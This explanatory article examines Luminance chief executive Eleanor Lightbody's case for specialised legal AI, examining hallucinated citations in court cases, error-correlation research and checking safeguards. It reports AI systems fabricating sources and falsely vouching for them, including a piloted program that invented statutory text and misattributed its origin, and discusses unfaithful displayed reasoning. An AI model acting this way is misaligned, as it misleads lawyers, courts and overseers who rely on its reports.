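# Eleanor Lightbody on trust, accuracy and hallucination in legal AI

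## Lightbody, Luminance and the problem of invented legal sources

Eleanor Lightbody is the chief executive of Luminance, a British company whose artificial intelligence (AI) software reads, drafts and negotiates contracts. She came to Luminance from cybersecurity rather than legal practice. She started her career as one of the first 30 employees of Darktrace, an AI cybersecurity company. There she built up the African operation and later ran the industrial division. She has led Luminance since January 2021.

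Mathematicians from the University of Cambridge founded Luminance in 2015. Lightbody said in Conventus Law's *LegalTech Soapbox* (2023) that its first customers were law firms that had to review huge volumes of documents before a merger. By 2023 in-house legal departments, human resources teams, barristers and police officers were also using the software. It can sort evidence for litigation, but contracts are the main business. One product, Luminance Corporate, makes a first pass over an incoming contract and colours each part according to whether it complies or poses a problem. Sales staff can also generate a contract from their company's templates without waiting for the legal department. Lightbody named Koch Industries, an American company with a legal team of 300, as a customer. She also said the software had analysed over 150 million documents, a company figure that is now more than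 three years old.

In interviews, Lightbody has argued that lawyers need AI built for legal work, that it must make clear when it has no answer, and that its users must be able to check each step. All three arguments respond to the problem of hallucination, which is AI output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by its source. Notorious examples include invented court cases.

### How a language model comes to invent a source

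A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing by having it guess the next piece, usually a word or part of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers when the guess is poor. After enough rounds, those numbers capture which pieces tend to follow which, but they are not a library of documents the program can consult.

To answer a question, the model treats the question as the beginning of a text and calculates a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software adds a likely piece and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. This process doesn't include looking anything up unless the product's makers have added a search that fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) gave much the same account in a footnote to *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*,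 a High Court judgment discussed below. She wrote that when models produce false information of this kind, it is "a result of their operational design".

Legal citations are easy to imitate through this process because they follow a regular pattern. An English case citation has two parties, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number, and a model can learn that pattern thoroughly without retaining every case that fits it. The most likely continuation will usually be the true one if the training text discussed the case often, but the model will still produce a continuation, in the same confident wording, if the case is obscure or no case on the point exists.

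### Three kinds of error

In 2023 a taxpayer named Harber, appealing against a penalty, gave a British tax tribunal the names, dates and summaries of nine earlier decisions that supported her case, but none of them was real. When the tribunal asked whether an AI system had generated them, she said this was "possible".

A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Another taxpayer, Zzaman, used AI to help write his arguments in a 2025 appeal. The cases he cited existed, but the tribunal found that they gave no authority for his arguments. Doughty Street Chambers' *Ayinde principles and AI hallucinations at the UKIPO* describes a dispute at the UK Intellectual Property Office in which three purported quotes were missing from the real decisions cited for them.

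The third error is to misread or miss a term in a document the lawyer supplied. Suppose a supply contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, and a schedule forty pages later lifts the cap for data breaches. A system that reports the cap but misses the schedule has invented nothing, but the client will still be wrong about how much the supplier could owe for a data breach.

Legal research, the search for statutes and court decisions that bear on a question, is prone to invented and misused sources because the model has to supply the authority from its training or from a search. In contract review, the model already has the text, so there is much less opportunity to invent a source and far more to misread the text or overlook parts of it. A missed clause is not strictly a hallucination, since the system has stated nothing false.

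Some errors are also harder to catch than others. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. A lookup like this cannot show whether a real case supports the argument, and Hicks writes that someone has to read the case to find out. For contracts, there may be no outside record to check against. In an article by the journalist Joanna Goodman, David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract software company, said that a cited rule either exists or does not, whereas a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal looks like proper work. Alex Smith of iManage, which also sells software to law firms, added that in court an opponent is looking for mistakes, while a mistake in a contract can go unnoticed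 until something goes wrong. Both men have products to sell, but they are right that mistakes in contracts are harder to catch.

### The court record

*Mata v Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, made the problem famous, and Lightbody has cited it in arguing for specialised legal AI. A lawyer filed material generated by ChatGPT, and neither the opposing side nor the court could find seven of the cases in it. The court ordered the lawyer to produce them. Sharp recounts that the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of looking for them, and submitted the result. Judge Kevin Castel called the legal analysis in one of the summaries "gibberish". He found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

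The leading English ruling came two years later, on 6 June 2025, when the High Court dealt with two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a housing claim against the London Borough of Haringey, a junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, carried the citation number of a real judgment about a charity's liability for business rates. The barrister denied using AI tools for research, though she later said she might have drawn on AI summaries in search results without realising they were AI-generated. The court reasoned that either she had included fake citations deliberately or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, but it did not decide which. It referred her to her regulator and chose not to start contempt proceedings.

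*Al-Haroun* was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank and another company, and here the use of AI was not in dispute. The claimant had done his own legal research with publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it. A court assistant reviewed the 45 resulting citations and found that 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them, did not support the point or were irrelevant to the application.

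The court said that freely available generative AI tools "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". This statement covers only free tools as they stood in mid-2025, not the products that law firms pay for, and it rests on the cases and guidance before the court rather than on any test. The court stressed the lawyer's duty to check every result against an authoritative source. A tribunal had suggested asking the tool not to answer if it is unsure, but the court did not think this would materially reduce the risk. Lightbody's demand that AI admit ignorance is aimed at the people who build the system, not its users, but the court's doubt suggests that an instruction from the user is not enough to make a tool do so.

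A case from May 2026 shows the same failure inside a large commercial firm. The firm, Pinsent Masons, had made a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a successor. The judge asked what power the court had to release the outgoing practitioner from liability as a liquidator. A junior associate put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. Judge Mullen's (2026) judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* reproduces long stretches of the chat.

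The program first cited rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is about inspecting court files. When the associate asked about rule 12.37 instead, its answer wrongly stated that paragraph (5) expressly covered release. That paragraph deals with who may apply when an administrator is being replaced. Asked for the exact wording, the program generated a false paragraph with two sub-clauses in correct statutory style. The model continues the text of the whole chat, so an early false claim makes matching false wording more likely later. When the associate asked where the quotation had come from, the program's answer was that it came from the associate's own message.

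The program's output also contained warnings, which makes the case awkward for any simple remedy. The reply with the invented wording advised checking it on the government's legislation website, and further reminders followed on the day the firm sent its letter, but nobody checked. The partner and the senior associate approved the letter without knowing that AI had been used. After Mullen searched the Rules and could not find the words, the firm sent a second letter, also prepared with AI, which described the passage as a "summary conclusion". According to the Law Gazette, the judge concluded that the firm had misled the court twice and meant the ruling to serve as a "public admonishment". UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) reports that he attributed the firm's conduct to a serious lack of care and judgment more than dishonesty.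 The firm reported itself to the solicitors' regulator.

The program displayed a statement of doubt, but it put this below a complete quotation that was ready to paste. If the program had not quoted the rule, the associate would have had to open the rule itself.

### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He began it in 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. On 9 June 2026 the list held 1,598 cases, including 1,115 American and 59 British ones. Amanda Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

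Each entry in Charlotin's list is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, a choice he calls a judgment call. Most entries concern fabricated citations, and some record only a warning rather than a punishment. The list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about.

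The total is still rising, but new cases may be slowing. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". The counts for the latest quarters may still rise, because he adds decisions as they come to light. The errors may also be getting harder to detect. Clay Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes and false statements of law, which a search for non-existent cases will not find.

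There is little sign that the problem has been solved in Britain either. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) writes that he knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected the technology to have solved the problem by now. His list, which includes suspected and disputed incidents, reached 100 in October 2026. About 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer, and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares describe his list and are not error rates for either group.

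That warning applies to every figure drawn from lists like these. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI or how many of those contain a fake that went unnoticed. Rates are easier to estimate in science, where the papers can be counted. Yian Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were hallucinated. Even that figure measures only the errors that remained in the papers, not how often a model makes them.

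The database also cannot show whether specialised legal AI is safer than a chatbot. In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 466 listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Of the 117 that named one, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT might appear more often because its answers are worse or because more people use it. The entries also cover almost none of Luminance's main business, contract review, because a misread clause reaches a court decision only if the parties dispute it, and even then the judge may never learn that software read the contract.

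## Lightbody's case for AI built for legal work

Lightbody's answer to invented cases is that lawyers need a different kind of AI. She has made the argument in pieces, over several interviews, and it comes to this:

1. Legal work is mostly text, and mistakes in it are expensive.
2. General chatbots produce an answer even when they have no good one.
3. A model trained on legal documents learns the many ways in which lawyers write the same clause.
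4. Lawyers should therefore use specialised AI.

Few people would dispute that legal work is mostly text or that errors in it can have serious consequences. Amplitude's *Meet the Next Gen Builder*, an undated write-up of a podcast interview with Lightbody, describes the work as "text-heavy, repetitive, and high-stakes", in the writer's words rather than hers. *Luminance debuts AI assistant for lawyers* (Brice, 2024) reports that Lightbody made a similar point in October 2024, saying that lawyers depend on precise and accurate language.

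According to the summary in UKTN's *The possibilities and perils of legal sector AI adoption*, Lightbody told lawyers in July 2024 to be wary of all-purpose models like ChatGPT and cited the New York lawyer who received fake case law from it, in what became *Mata v Avianca*. UKTN quotes her directly as saying that Luminance's AI was "much like a lawyer that has gone through legal school", with years of training and exposure to millions of documents.

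Luminance had already explained the reasoning in an unsigned blog post, *Why the 'Word of the Year' highlights the need for specialised AI* (2023). The company argued that generative AI can't always be relied on for the right answer because it always aims to produce something plausible. That is true, but it also applies to legal language models, because they too work by choosing likely next words. Training on contracts changes which words are likely but does not by itself teach a model to stop when it has no answer.

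Lightbody's conclusion, as she told Amplitude, is that lawyers need "specialized AI that really understands legal contracts" and "doesn't make up answers". She sells this kind of product, which is a reason to check her reasoning but not to dismiss it. Understanding contracts and not making up answers are separate abilities. A developer can train a general model to decline questions, and a model trained only on contracts could still invent a clause. Lightbody told Brice that Luminance's developers had specifically trained its AI to pass questions it can't answer to a human, so the company evidently doesn't expect training on legal documents alone to prevent made-up answers.

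### What a model can learn from contracts

Lightbody's best example is the change-of-control clause. It gives one party to a contract a right, often the right to end it, if someone new takes control of the other party. A bank that buys software from a small supplier might want to end the contract if a competitor bought the supplier. A prospective buyer would want to know that in advance, so its lawyers look for these clauses in all the supplier's important contracts. Contrary Research reports in an investor's profile of Luminance that companies had to search thousands of contracts for such clauses during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this work helped Luminance win corporate customers.

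One version of the clause might read:

> The Customer may terminate this Agreement on 30 days' written notice following a Change of Control of the Supplier. "Change of Control" means that any person acquires more than 50% of the voting rights in the Supplier.

Another might read:

> If a majority of the votes exercisable by the Supplier's shareholders passes to a single holder, the Customer may end this Agreement by giving thirty days' written notice.

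Both clauses give the customer the same right after the same event, but a search for "change of control" finds only the first. A lawyer can get a similar result without a separate clause. Many contracts forbid the supplier to assign the contract, meaning to transfer it to someone else, without the customer's consent. One extra sentence, which a hurried reader could easily miss, can make a sale of most of the supplier's shares count as an assignment.

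Lightbody told Brice that the AI has learned that such a clause might be "written 100 different ways", but that there might be yet another. She said new customers improve the product because their contracts contain wordings new to the software, and she thinks this variety matters more than the size of a fixed collection.

A plausible explanation is that a language model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and training tends to give passages with similar meanings similar numbers. Contrary Research reports that Luminance's developers saw this in internal trials, where a multilingual model grouped equivalent clauses from different European languages together. They also worked on telling whether two clauses agree or conflict when only a few words differ, as with "The Supplier may assign" and "the Supplier may not assign". The company's older rule-based software had handled such cases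 poorly.

Legal training probably helps a model to read contracts, but it is harder to say how much. If there is always another way to write the clause, the model must sometimes recognise wording it has never seen, and a broad command of English may help with that as much as another million contracts. General models have also been trained on plenty of contracts, since American listed companies have to publish their important ones, and will have seen many change-of-control clauses. Luminance's advantage has to come from private contracts that contain something the public ones lack.

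Luminance does have private contracts. Brice reports that the law firms among its first customers let it train its AI on some of the contracts they had worked on. Contrary Research adds that Slaughter and May, a London firm that later invested in the company, supplied anonymised data and had its experts check the results.

The company's often-cited figure of 150 million documents may not be the size of the training set. In 2023 Lightbody said the software had *analysed* over 150 million documents. The company's blog post that November described the model as having been "exposed to" that many, and according to Brice's article the model was *trained* on them. These claims are different because software can analyse a customer's contract without learning from it.

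### From a fake case to a contract

The New York case supports specialised AI less strongly than Lightbody and the company have suggested. According to the International Bar Association's *AI's implications for law firms*, the lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, looking for earlier cases similar to his client's. McGrath (2024) writes in *AI hallucination* that ChatGPT even generated assurances that the cases were real and that he could find them on LexisNexis and Westlaw, two large legal databases.

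This is good evidence that asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is no check, but poor evidence about contract review, where the model already has the text. A Luminance user usually starts with a contract open in Microsoft Word. When the company launched its chatbot, Ask Lumi, its example questions included who the parties are and whether the agreement is assignable. A fair comparison would give both tools the same contract, since ChatGPT could then work from the same text.

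An article in Startups Magazine claims that a general chatbot is far more prone to hallucination than a specialised legal tool. That may be right, but *Mata* does not show it, because nobody asked a specialised tool Schwartz's question.

Training on contracts would probably not have saved Schwartz either. It would have taught a model a lot about how an airline words its conditions of carriage, but very little about which judgments New York courts have given. He needed to search a database of cases and read what he found. A general model with access to such a database is better equipped for that than a contract model without one.

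More charitably, Lightbody may be using the example to illustrate a tendency to answer when the right response is to decline, which could do damage in contract work too. If a user asks for the liability cap in a contract that has none, a model inclined to fill gaps might report the usual figure of twelve months' fees as a term of the contract. Lightbody is right to worry about this. But a failed search for court decisions in early 2023 doesn't show whether general models make this mistake with contracts more often than legal ones do.

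### From one legal model to a mixture

When Lightbody gave the UKTN interview, Luminance still presented itself as the owner of a single legal model. In its May announcement of Ask Lumi, Luminance (2023) called the underlying technology a Legal Pre-Trained Transformer, or LPT, a play on the "GPT" in ChatGPT, and said that it "learns solely from legally verified documents". The company's chairman, Robert Webb, compared ChatGPT to a well-read dinner guest and Luminance's model to someone who has studied law. Luminance (2023) went further in a blog post the following month, promising the benefits of generative AI while "eliminating the risk" of hallucinations. This was a much stronger promise than Lightbody's later one that the AI will hand over what it does not know.

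The single model was still the selling point in April 2024, when Luminance (2024) announced a $40 million funding round and Lightbody called its product "the most advanced legal LLM available today". (LLM stands for large language model.)

By February 2025 the description had changed. Announcing another $75 million, Luminance (2025) wrote of a "Mixture of Experts", also known as its "Panel of Judges". Luminance uses the first term for several models that work together and check one another, although engineers normally use it for a single model with specialised parts. Lightbody told the technology site TechCrunch that different models are good at different things and that "what you want is to have a mixed model approach", in an interview reposted as Kowatek's *Legal AI-startup Luminance, backed by the late Mike Lynch, raises $75M* (2025). The same article still used the older description,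 contrasting Luminance's LPT with the general-purpose models that rival start-ups build on.

Luminance's mixture includes proprietary models, open-source models that Luminance has fine-tuned, and commercial models, according to an undated company page, *Our technology*. Neither Lightbody's remark nor the funding announcement had made clear whose models were used. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a narrower set, here legal documents. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Graham Sills, the co-founder who directs Luminance's AI work, said in an interview published by Luminance that the company can specialise a model for law in days. When a promising new model appears, public or commercial, his team tests it against Luminance's own data and adds it if it does well.

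This is a sensible way to build a product, but it means the 2023 claim no longer holds, because a system that includes commercial and open-source models has not learned solely from legally verified documents.

In June 2026 Luminance again gave prominence to a legal model of its own, Luna Crescent. In *The era of vertical AI is here*, Sills explains that the company built Luna to add legal expertise to what general models can already do. He writes that Luna is "not a replacement for foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Luminance uses those models where they give the best results and Luna where a specialist model does better. The company reports that Luna beat general models on a test that the company designed.

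Sills gives more detail about Luna's training than the company gave about the LPT in its launch announcement. The platform has been exposed to over 220 million documents, but Luna learned from a much smaller selection, covering about 3.4 million "legal concepts and data points". His team chose difficult examples, including complex agreements, awkward file formats and obscure drafting. They trained the model to extract what a document contains and to report when something is missing, as the question about the absent liability cap requires. Luna also runs in Luminance's own cloud environment, so the company has less need to send customers' contracts to outside model providers, which benefits cautious legal departments regardless of the model's accuracy.

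Luminance said in its launch announcement that it fine-tuned Luna on part of its legal dataset. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, which Luminance did not identify in the announcement or in Sills's article. It could be one of the company's own earlier models or an open general-purpose one. If it was the latter, Sills's claim in the announcement that customers finally have a model "built for their work rather than borrowed from elsewhere" would be only half right. Sills, not Lightbody, spoke for the company at the launch, and Salivio (2026) also quotes only him in *Luminance launches Luna Crescent contract AI model*.

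### What remains of the contrast with general AI

Lightbody's own statements from 2026 have a different emphasis. In January the company released an update that keeps the history of a customer's negotiations, so someone renewing a contract can see who agreed to a term and why. In a statement carried by LegalTechTalk, Lightbody said the new platform "remembers, reasons, and stays with the work", and that this set it apart from anything else on the market.

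Days later, Lightbody had to defend AI built for legal work as a category after Anthropic, the developer of the general-purpose model Claude, released a legal plug-in and shares in several large legal publishers fell. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) warned of trouble for any vendor whose product was little more than a wrapper around another company's model. SenGupta (2026), in *The Anthropic legal plug-in palaver*, reports that Lightbody agreed that "tools built as thin layers on top of general AI" would be exposed, but expected systems that retain a customer's institutional knowledge to last.

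Buyers were divided. Eric Dodson Greenberg, general counsel of Cox Media Group, told SenGupta that he would not use the plug-in, because legal-only platforms offered better security, accuracy and specialised training. Amir Mehdi of Deutsche Bank, who used to run legal operations at Barclays, thought in-house teams already paying for Anthropic's products might simply use it. By May, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Freshfields, Quinn Emanuel and other large firms were using Claude on live matters, and that it also powered Harvey and Legora, two of the best-known legal AI products.

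A record of a customer's past deals is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model needs legal training. A general model could use the same negotiation history if someone stored it and supplied it at the right moment. On this point Lightbody is defending software built around legal work, which is probably easier to defend than a legally trained model.

The difference between Luminance and its rivals has also narrowed. Roko's Basilisk's *Luminance Bets On Legal Memory*, a newsletter from March 2026, observes that Harvey began with OpenAI's models and later added others along with custom-trained parts, while Luminance began with its own model and later added commercial ones. Luminance still has Luna, as well as private contracts it can use to train models and choose between them. But it has not published how much of a customer's work goes to Luna and how much to general models, so outsiders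 cannot tell how much of the product is its own technology.

The newsletter describes owning a specialised model as a bet on how fast general ones improve. Luminance has hedged that bet because, by Sills's account of the system, it will use a new general model if that model reads contracts better than Luna does.

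## How Lightbody says Luminance's answers are checked

Some of Luminance's answers will be wrong whichever mix of models it uses. Lightbody argues that users can trust the product because several models check each other's work, the system passes a question to a person when its confidence is low, and users can see where an answer came from. Most of the technical detail comes from Graham Sills.

The hardest error for all three to catch is the one in the earlier supply contract example, where the system reports the liability cap but misses the schedule that lifts it for data breaches.

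### Several models on one question

According to Luminance's summary of one of her podcast interviews, Lightbody thinks trustworthy legal AI requires several models checking each other's work to ensure consensus. Amplitude uses the phrase "probabilistic consensus" without defining it, but it presumably means that the system weighs how many models agree and how confident each one is.

Sills gave a fuller account in an interview Luminance (2025) published that September. He said the models in the company's Panel of Judges "check each other's homework" as they process a request. An orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the models, then validates the final output "like a supreme judge". He did not explain what this layer does when the models disagree, or whether it is a language model.

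Sills also said that the panel lets Luminance use the best model for each part of a task. That is useful, but it doesn't check the answers. If one model finds the relevant clauses but misses a schedule, the model that summarises them can't correct the omission, because it never receives the schedule.

When two models do answer the same question, the value of the comparison depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on an average of 2.5 questions (5% of 5% of 1,000). If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on 25. The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so nothing alerts the user.

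| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong, error unnoticed | about 2.5 | 25 |
| Answers conflict, question goes to a person | about 95 | 50 |
| Answers agree | about 905 | 950 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | about 0.3% | about 2.6% |

The check is still worth having with the larger overlap, because one model alone would have let through all 50 errors. But a larger overlap also means fewer conflicts, so a customer would see fewer interruptions and might conclude that the system had improved when it was letting through ten times as many errors.

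Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure the share of all their errors that they have in common. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

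The pattern holds for questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models also tended to miss questions whose right answer was "none of the above", choosing a concrete, plausible option instead. This is worrying for contract review, where the right answer is often that the contract doesn't contain the clause in question.

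Other research is more favourable to the panel. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. If each model is wrong on a share *p* of questions and the correlation is *ρ*, both are wrong on a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). At a correlation of 0.47, the two invented models would both be wrong on about 25 questions in 1,000, so the right-hand column of the table is not especially pessimistic. One model asked twice would be wrong both times on about 35.

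Mixing model families therefore helps somewhat, but it barely improved accuracy among equally strong models on hard mathematics and science tests. Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found slightly more excess overlap in mistakes between models with no shared training lineage than between models with a shared one.

These experiments mostly tested knowledge or problem-solving, whereas a contract model is given the text it analyses. The closest comparison is another part of the study by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' errors overlapped again. The researchers also found that a model judging other models' answers marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake itself. If Luminance's "supreme judge" is a language model, it could have this weakness too.

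Contract software can also create a shared error before any model reads the contract. Sills lists embedding models among those on the panel, and developers often use these to find the passages in a long document that seem relevant to a question. If Luminance uses them this way and the search misses the schedule, every model will receive the same incomplete text and give the same wrong cap, even if the models were trained differently.

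### Passing a question to a person

According to Amplitude, Lightbody insists that lawyers prefer an "I don't know" to four contradictory answers. She also thinks that such an admission makes people "feel empowered to use it" and less wary of the change.

A lawyer would plausibly prefer an honest refusal to four contradictory answers. That preference is less obvious when the alternative is one answer that is probably right, which is the usual case. Conflicting answers can also be informative. If three models answer that a clause allows assignment and a fourth answers that it does not, the clause may be ambiguous, and the lawyer may learn more from seeing both readings than from "I don't know".

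Luminance's podcast summary describes a return to human oversight "when confidence thresholds aren't met". Such a system gives each answer a confidence score and refers those below a set level to a lawyer. Suppose a single model would get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. With a low threshold, it might refer 50 questions and catch 20 of the errors, leaving 30. With a higher one, it might refer 300 and leave only 10. The lawyer would then have 250 more questions to answer, but 20 fewer errors would remain. That could be worthwhile in a large acquisition but not for a stack of routine confidentiality agreements.

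In the Colombian results, some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions. A rule that sent a question to a lawyer whenever any of the 15 models disagreed would have caught nearly every error, because there were only five questions that every model got wrong. But the lawyer would still have had to review at least two-thirds of the questions. A smaller panel of strong models would disagree less often, but there would be more questions that every model got wrong.

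Lightbody is right that models do not defer reliably unless their developers work at it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Even a wild guess at someone's birthday therefore earns a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. If tests deducted nine points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more than 90% likely to be right.

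In a small demonstration, the same paper's researchers asked an open-source model for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A panel would probably catch this sort of error, because arbitrary guesses rarely match. A plausible misreading is much harder to catch, since several models may arrive at it independently and with high confidence.

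The model never defers when it is confidently wrong, and the schedule that lifts the liability cap could easily cause such an error. The model has found a clear clause that seems to answer the question, so it is unlikely to report doubt. Geva Pipek (2026), in *Position*, argues that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at distinguishing what they have learned from what they haven't. The argument concerns factual questions answered without documents, so it applies only partly to contracts. Still, a model that makes fewer errors may be no better at flagging the ones that remain.

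It is difficult to judge how well Luminance manages this, because its public descriptions of the system don't include a threshold, a deferral rate, a count of the errors that get past the panel or an explanation of how the system calculates confidence. Luminance offers a white paper on the panel to people who request it, but the paper's public page gives no figures either. The company has published only a general description of the parts and a claim about the accuracy of its Luna Crescent model.

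### What a user can check

The third safeguard is that users can check the software's work themselves. When Luminance announced Agent Lumi, a version of its software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, Lightbody told Brice that users could audit "every step" it took and see, for example, where in a contract it had found information.

These checks deserve different amounts of trust, and a cited passage is the most useful. Sills said that Luminance points directly to the passages on which an answer relies, so a lawyer can open the contract, read the clause and decide whether it supports the answer, regardless of how the model arrived at the citation. Software can do part of this check by confirming that the quoted words appear in the document.

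A record of actions can also be reliable if ordinary software keeps it. Such a log could record that Agent Lumi opened a contract, changed clause 14 and sent the draft to a manager for approval. But Luminance (2024) promised in its announcement that the user could "see and refine each step of the thought process". Sills also spoke of models that show their step-by-step logic, which suggests text that a model writes to explain its answer.

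That text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the question changes the model's answer but never appears in the displayed reasoning. In contract work, a sales manager might ask the software to confirm that an agreement is assignable. The wording of the request could push the model towards yes, and the explanation might cite only the clauses that support that answer, without mentioning the wording.

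*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several experiments with hidden hints and reports evidence that some models keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found displayed reasoning to be frequently unfaithful in natural settings too, not just in tests with artificial hints. But there is also evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem.

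Displayed reasoning still has some value. If the software works out the last day for giving notice, a lawyer can check the dates and the arithmetic, whatever happened inside the model. But a sensible explanation isn't evidence that the system considered everything it should have.

None of these checks reveals a missed clause. For the supply contract, Luminance could cite the liability cap accurately, link to it and explain it in good legal English, but still miss the exception. Everything the lawyer checked would be correct, and the only sure way to discover the exception would be to read the contract.

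### Handing over the reins

Lightbody expects the checking to decrease. She told Brice that the more users audit the software's steps, the more they can "really hand over the reins in time". A partner treats a new associate the same way, closely reviewing what they do at first and giving them more freedom after a run of good work.

A run of good answers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, though. If a lawyer checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This assumes the lawyer would have noticed any error, and checking citations alone doesn't ensure that. Luminance also adds new models when they do well in its tests, so a customer who used it last spring may have used a different mix of models from the current one.

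People may also relax sooner than the evidence warrants. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following bad advice from missing problems that the system did not flag. The second mistake would let the schedule through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

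It is less clear that lawyers behave this way. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that lawyers and judges are especially prone to over-reliance, but it cites court cases, not an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some evidence against this. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Where experts doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker.

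Studies of judges who use software to assess a defendant's risk are also reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026) finds no sign in them that judges treat the software as a shortcut, and reports that a field trial with 1,891 cases found no effect. But a judge with a risk score still has to decide the case. Companies buy contract software largely so that their lawyers can read less, and a lawyer who reads less has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

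*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Reading one cited clause is much easier than searching a long contract, so source citation should help lawyers catch misreadings. Lightbody's argument is more doubtful for omissions, because checking that nothing is missing can take as long as the original review. To check for omissions, a company could have lawyers read a random sample of contracts before they see the software's answers. This would show how many clauses the software misses, and asking people to decide first has also been found to reduce over-reliance.

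Mistakes matter more with Agent Lumi because it acts on what it reads. In the same announcement, Luminance defined an active agent as one that makes decisions "without needing human oversight", and Lightbody spoke of approaching "full automation". In one example, though, a salesperson could ask Agent Lumi to mark up a confidentiality agreement and obtain any approvals required, which leaves room for a person to intervene. Agent Lumi could also update a company's standards and templates if staff kept negotiating the same term. A mistake in a template would pass into every later contract based on it. Sills said in the announcement that automation helps only when a lawyer can "review and critique" the reasoning behind it, yet an undated Luminance page advertises agents that need "minimal setup or manual checkpoints".

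Luminance's legal terms leave much less room for automation. In customer terms updated in July 2024, three months before it announced Agent Lumi, Luminance (2024) states that all results "require manual interpretation" and that customers should place no legal reliance on the outputs. The company does promise that the product will work broadly as documented. If it doesn't, the customer's remedy under that promise is a repair, a replacement or a refund of unused fees. Luminance's *AI and Legal Disclaimer*, a notice on its help site, adds that outputs "must be reviewed" and that customers use them at their "own and sole risk". Brice reports that the company also warned at the launch of Agent Lumi that the human is still liable if something is incorrect.

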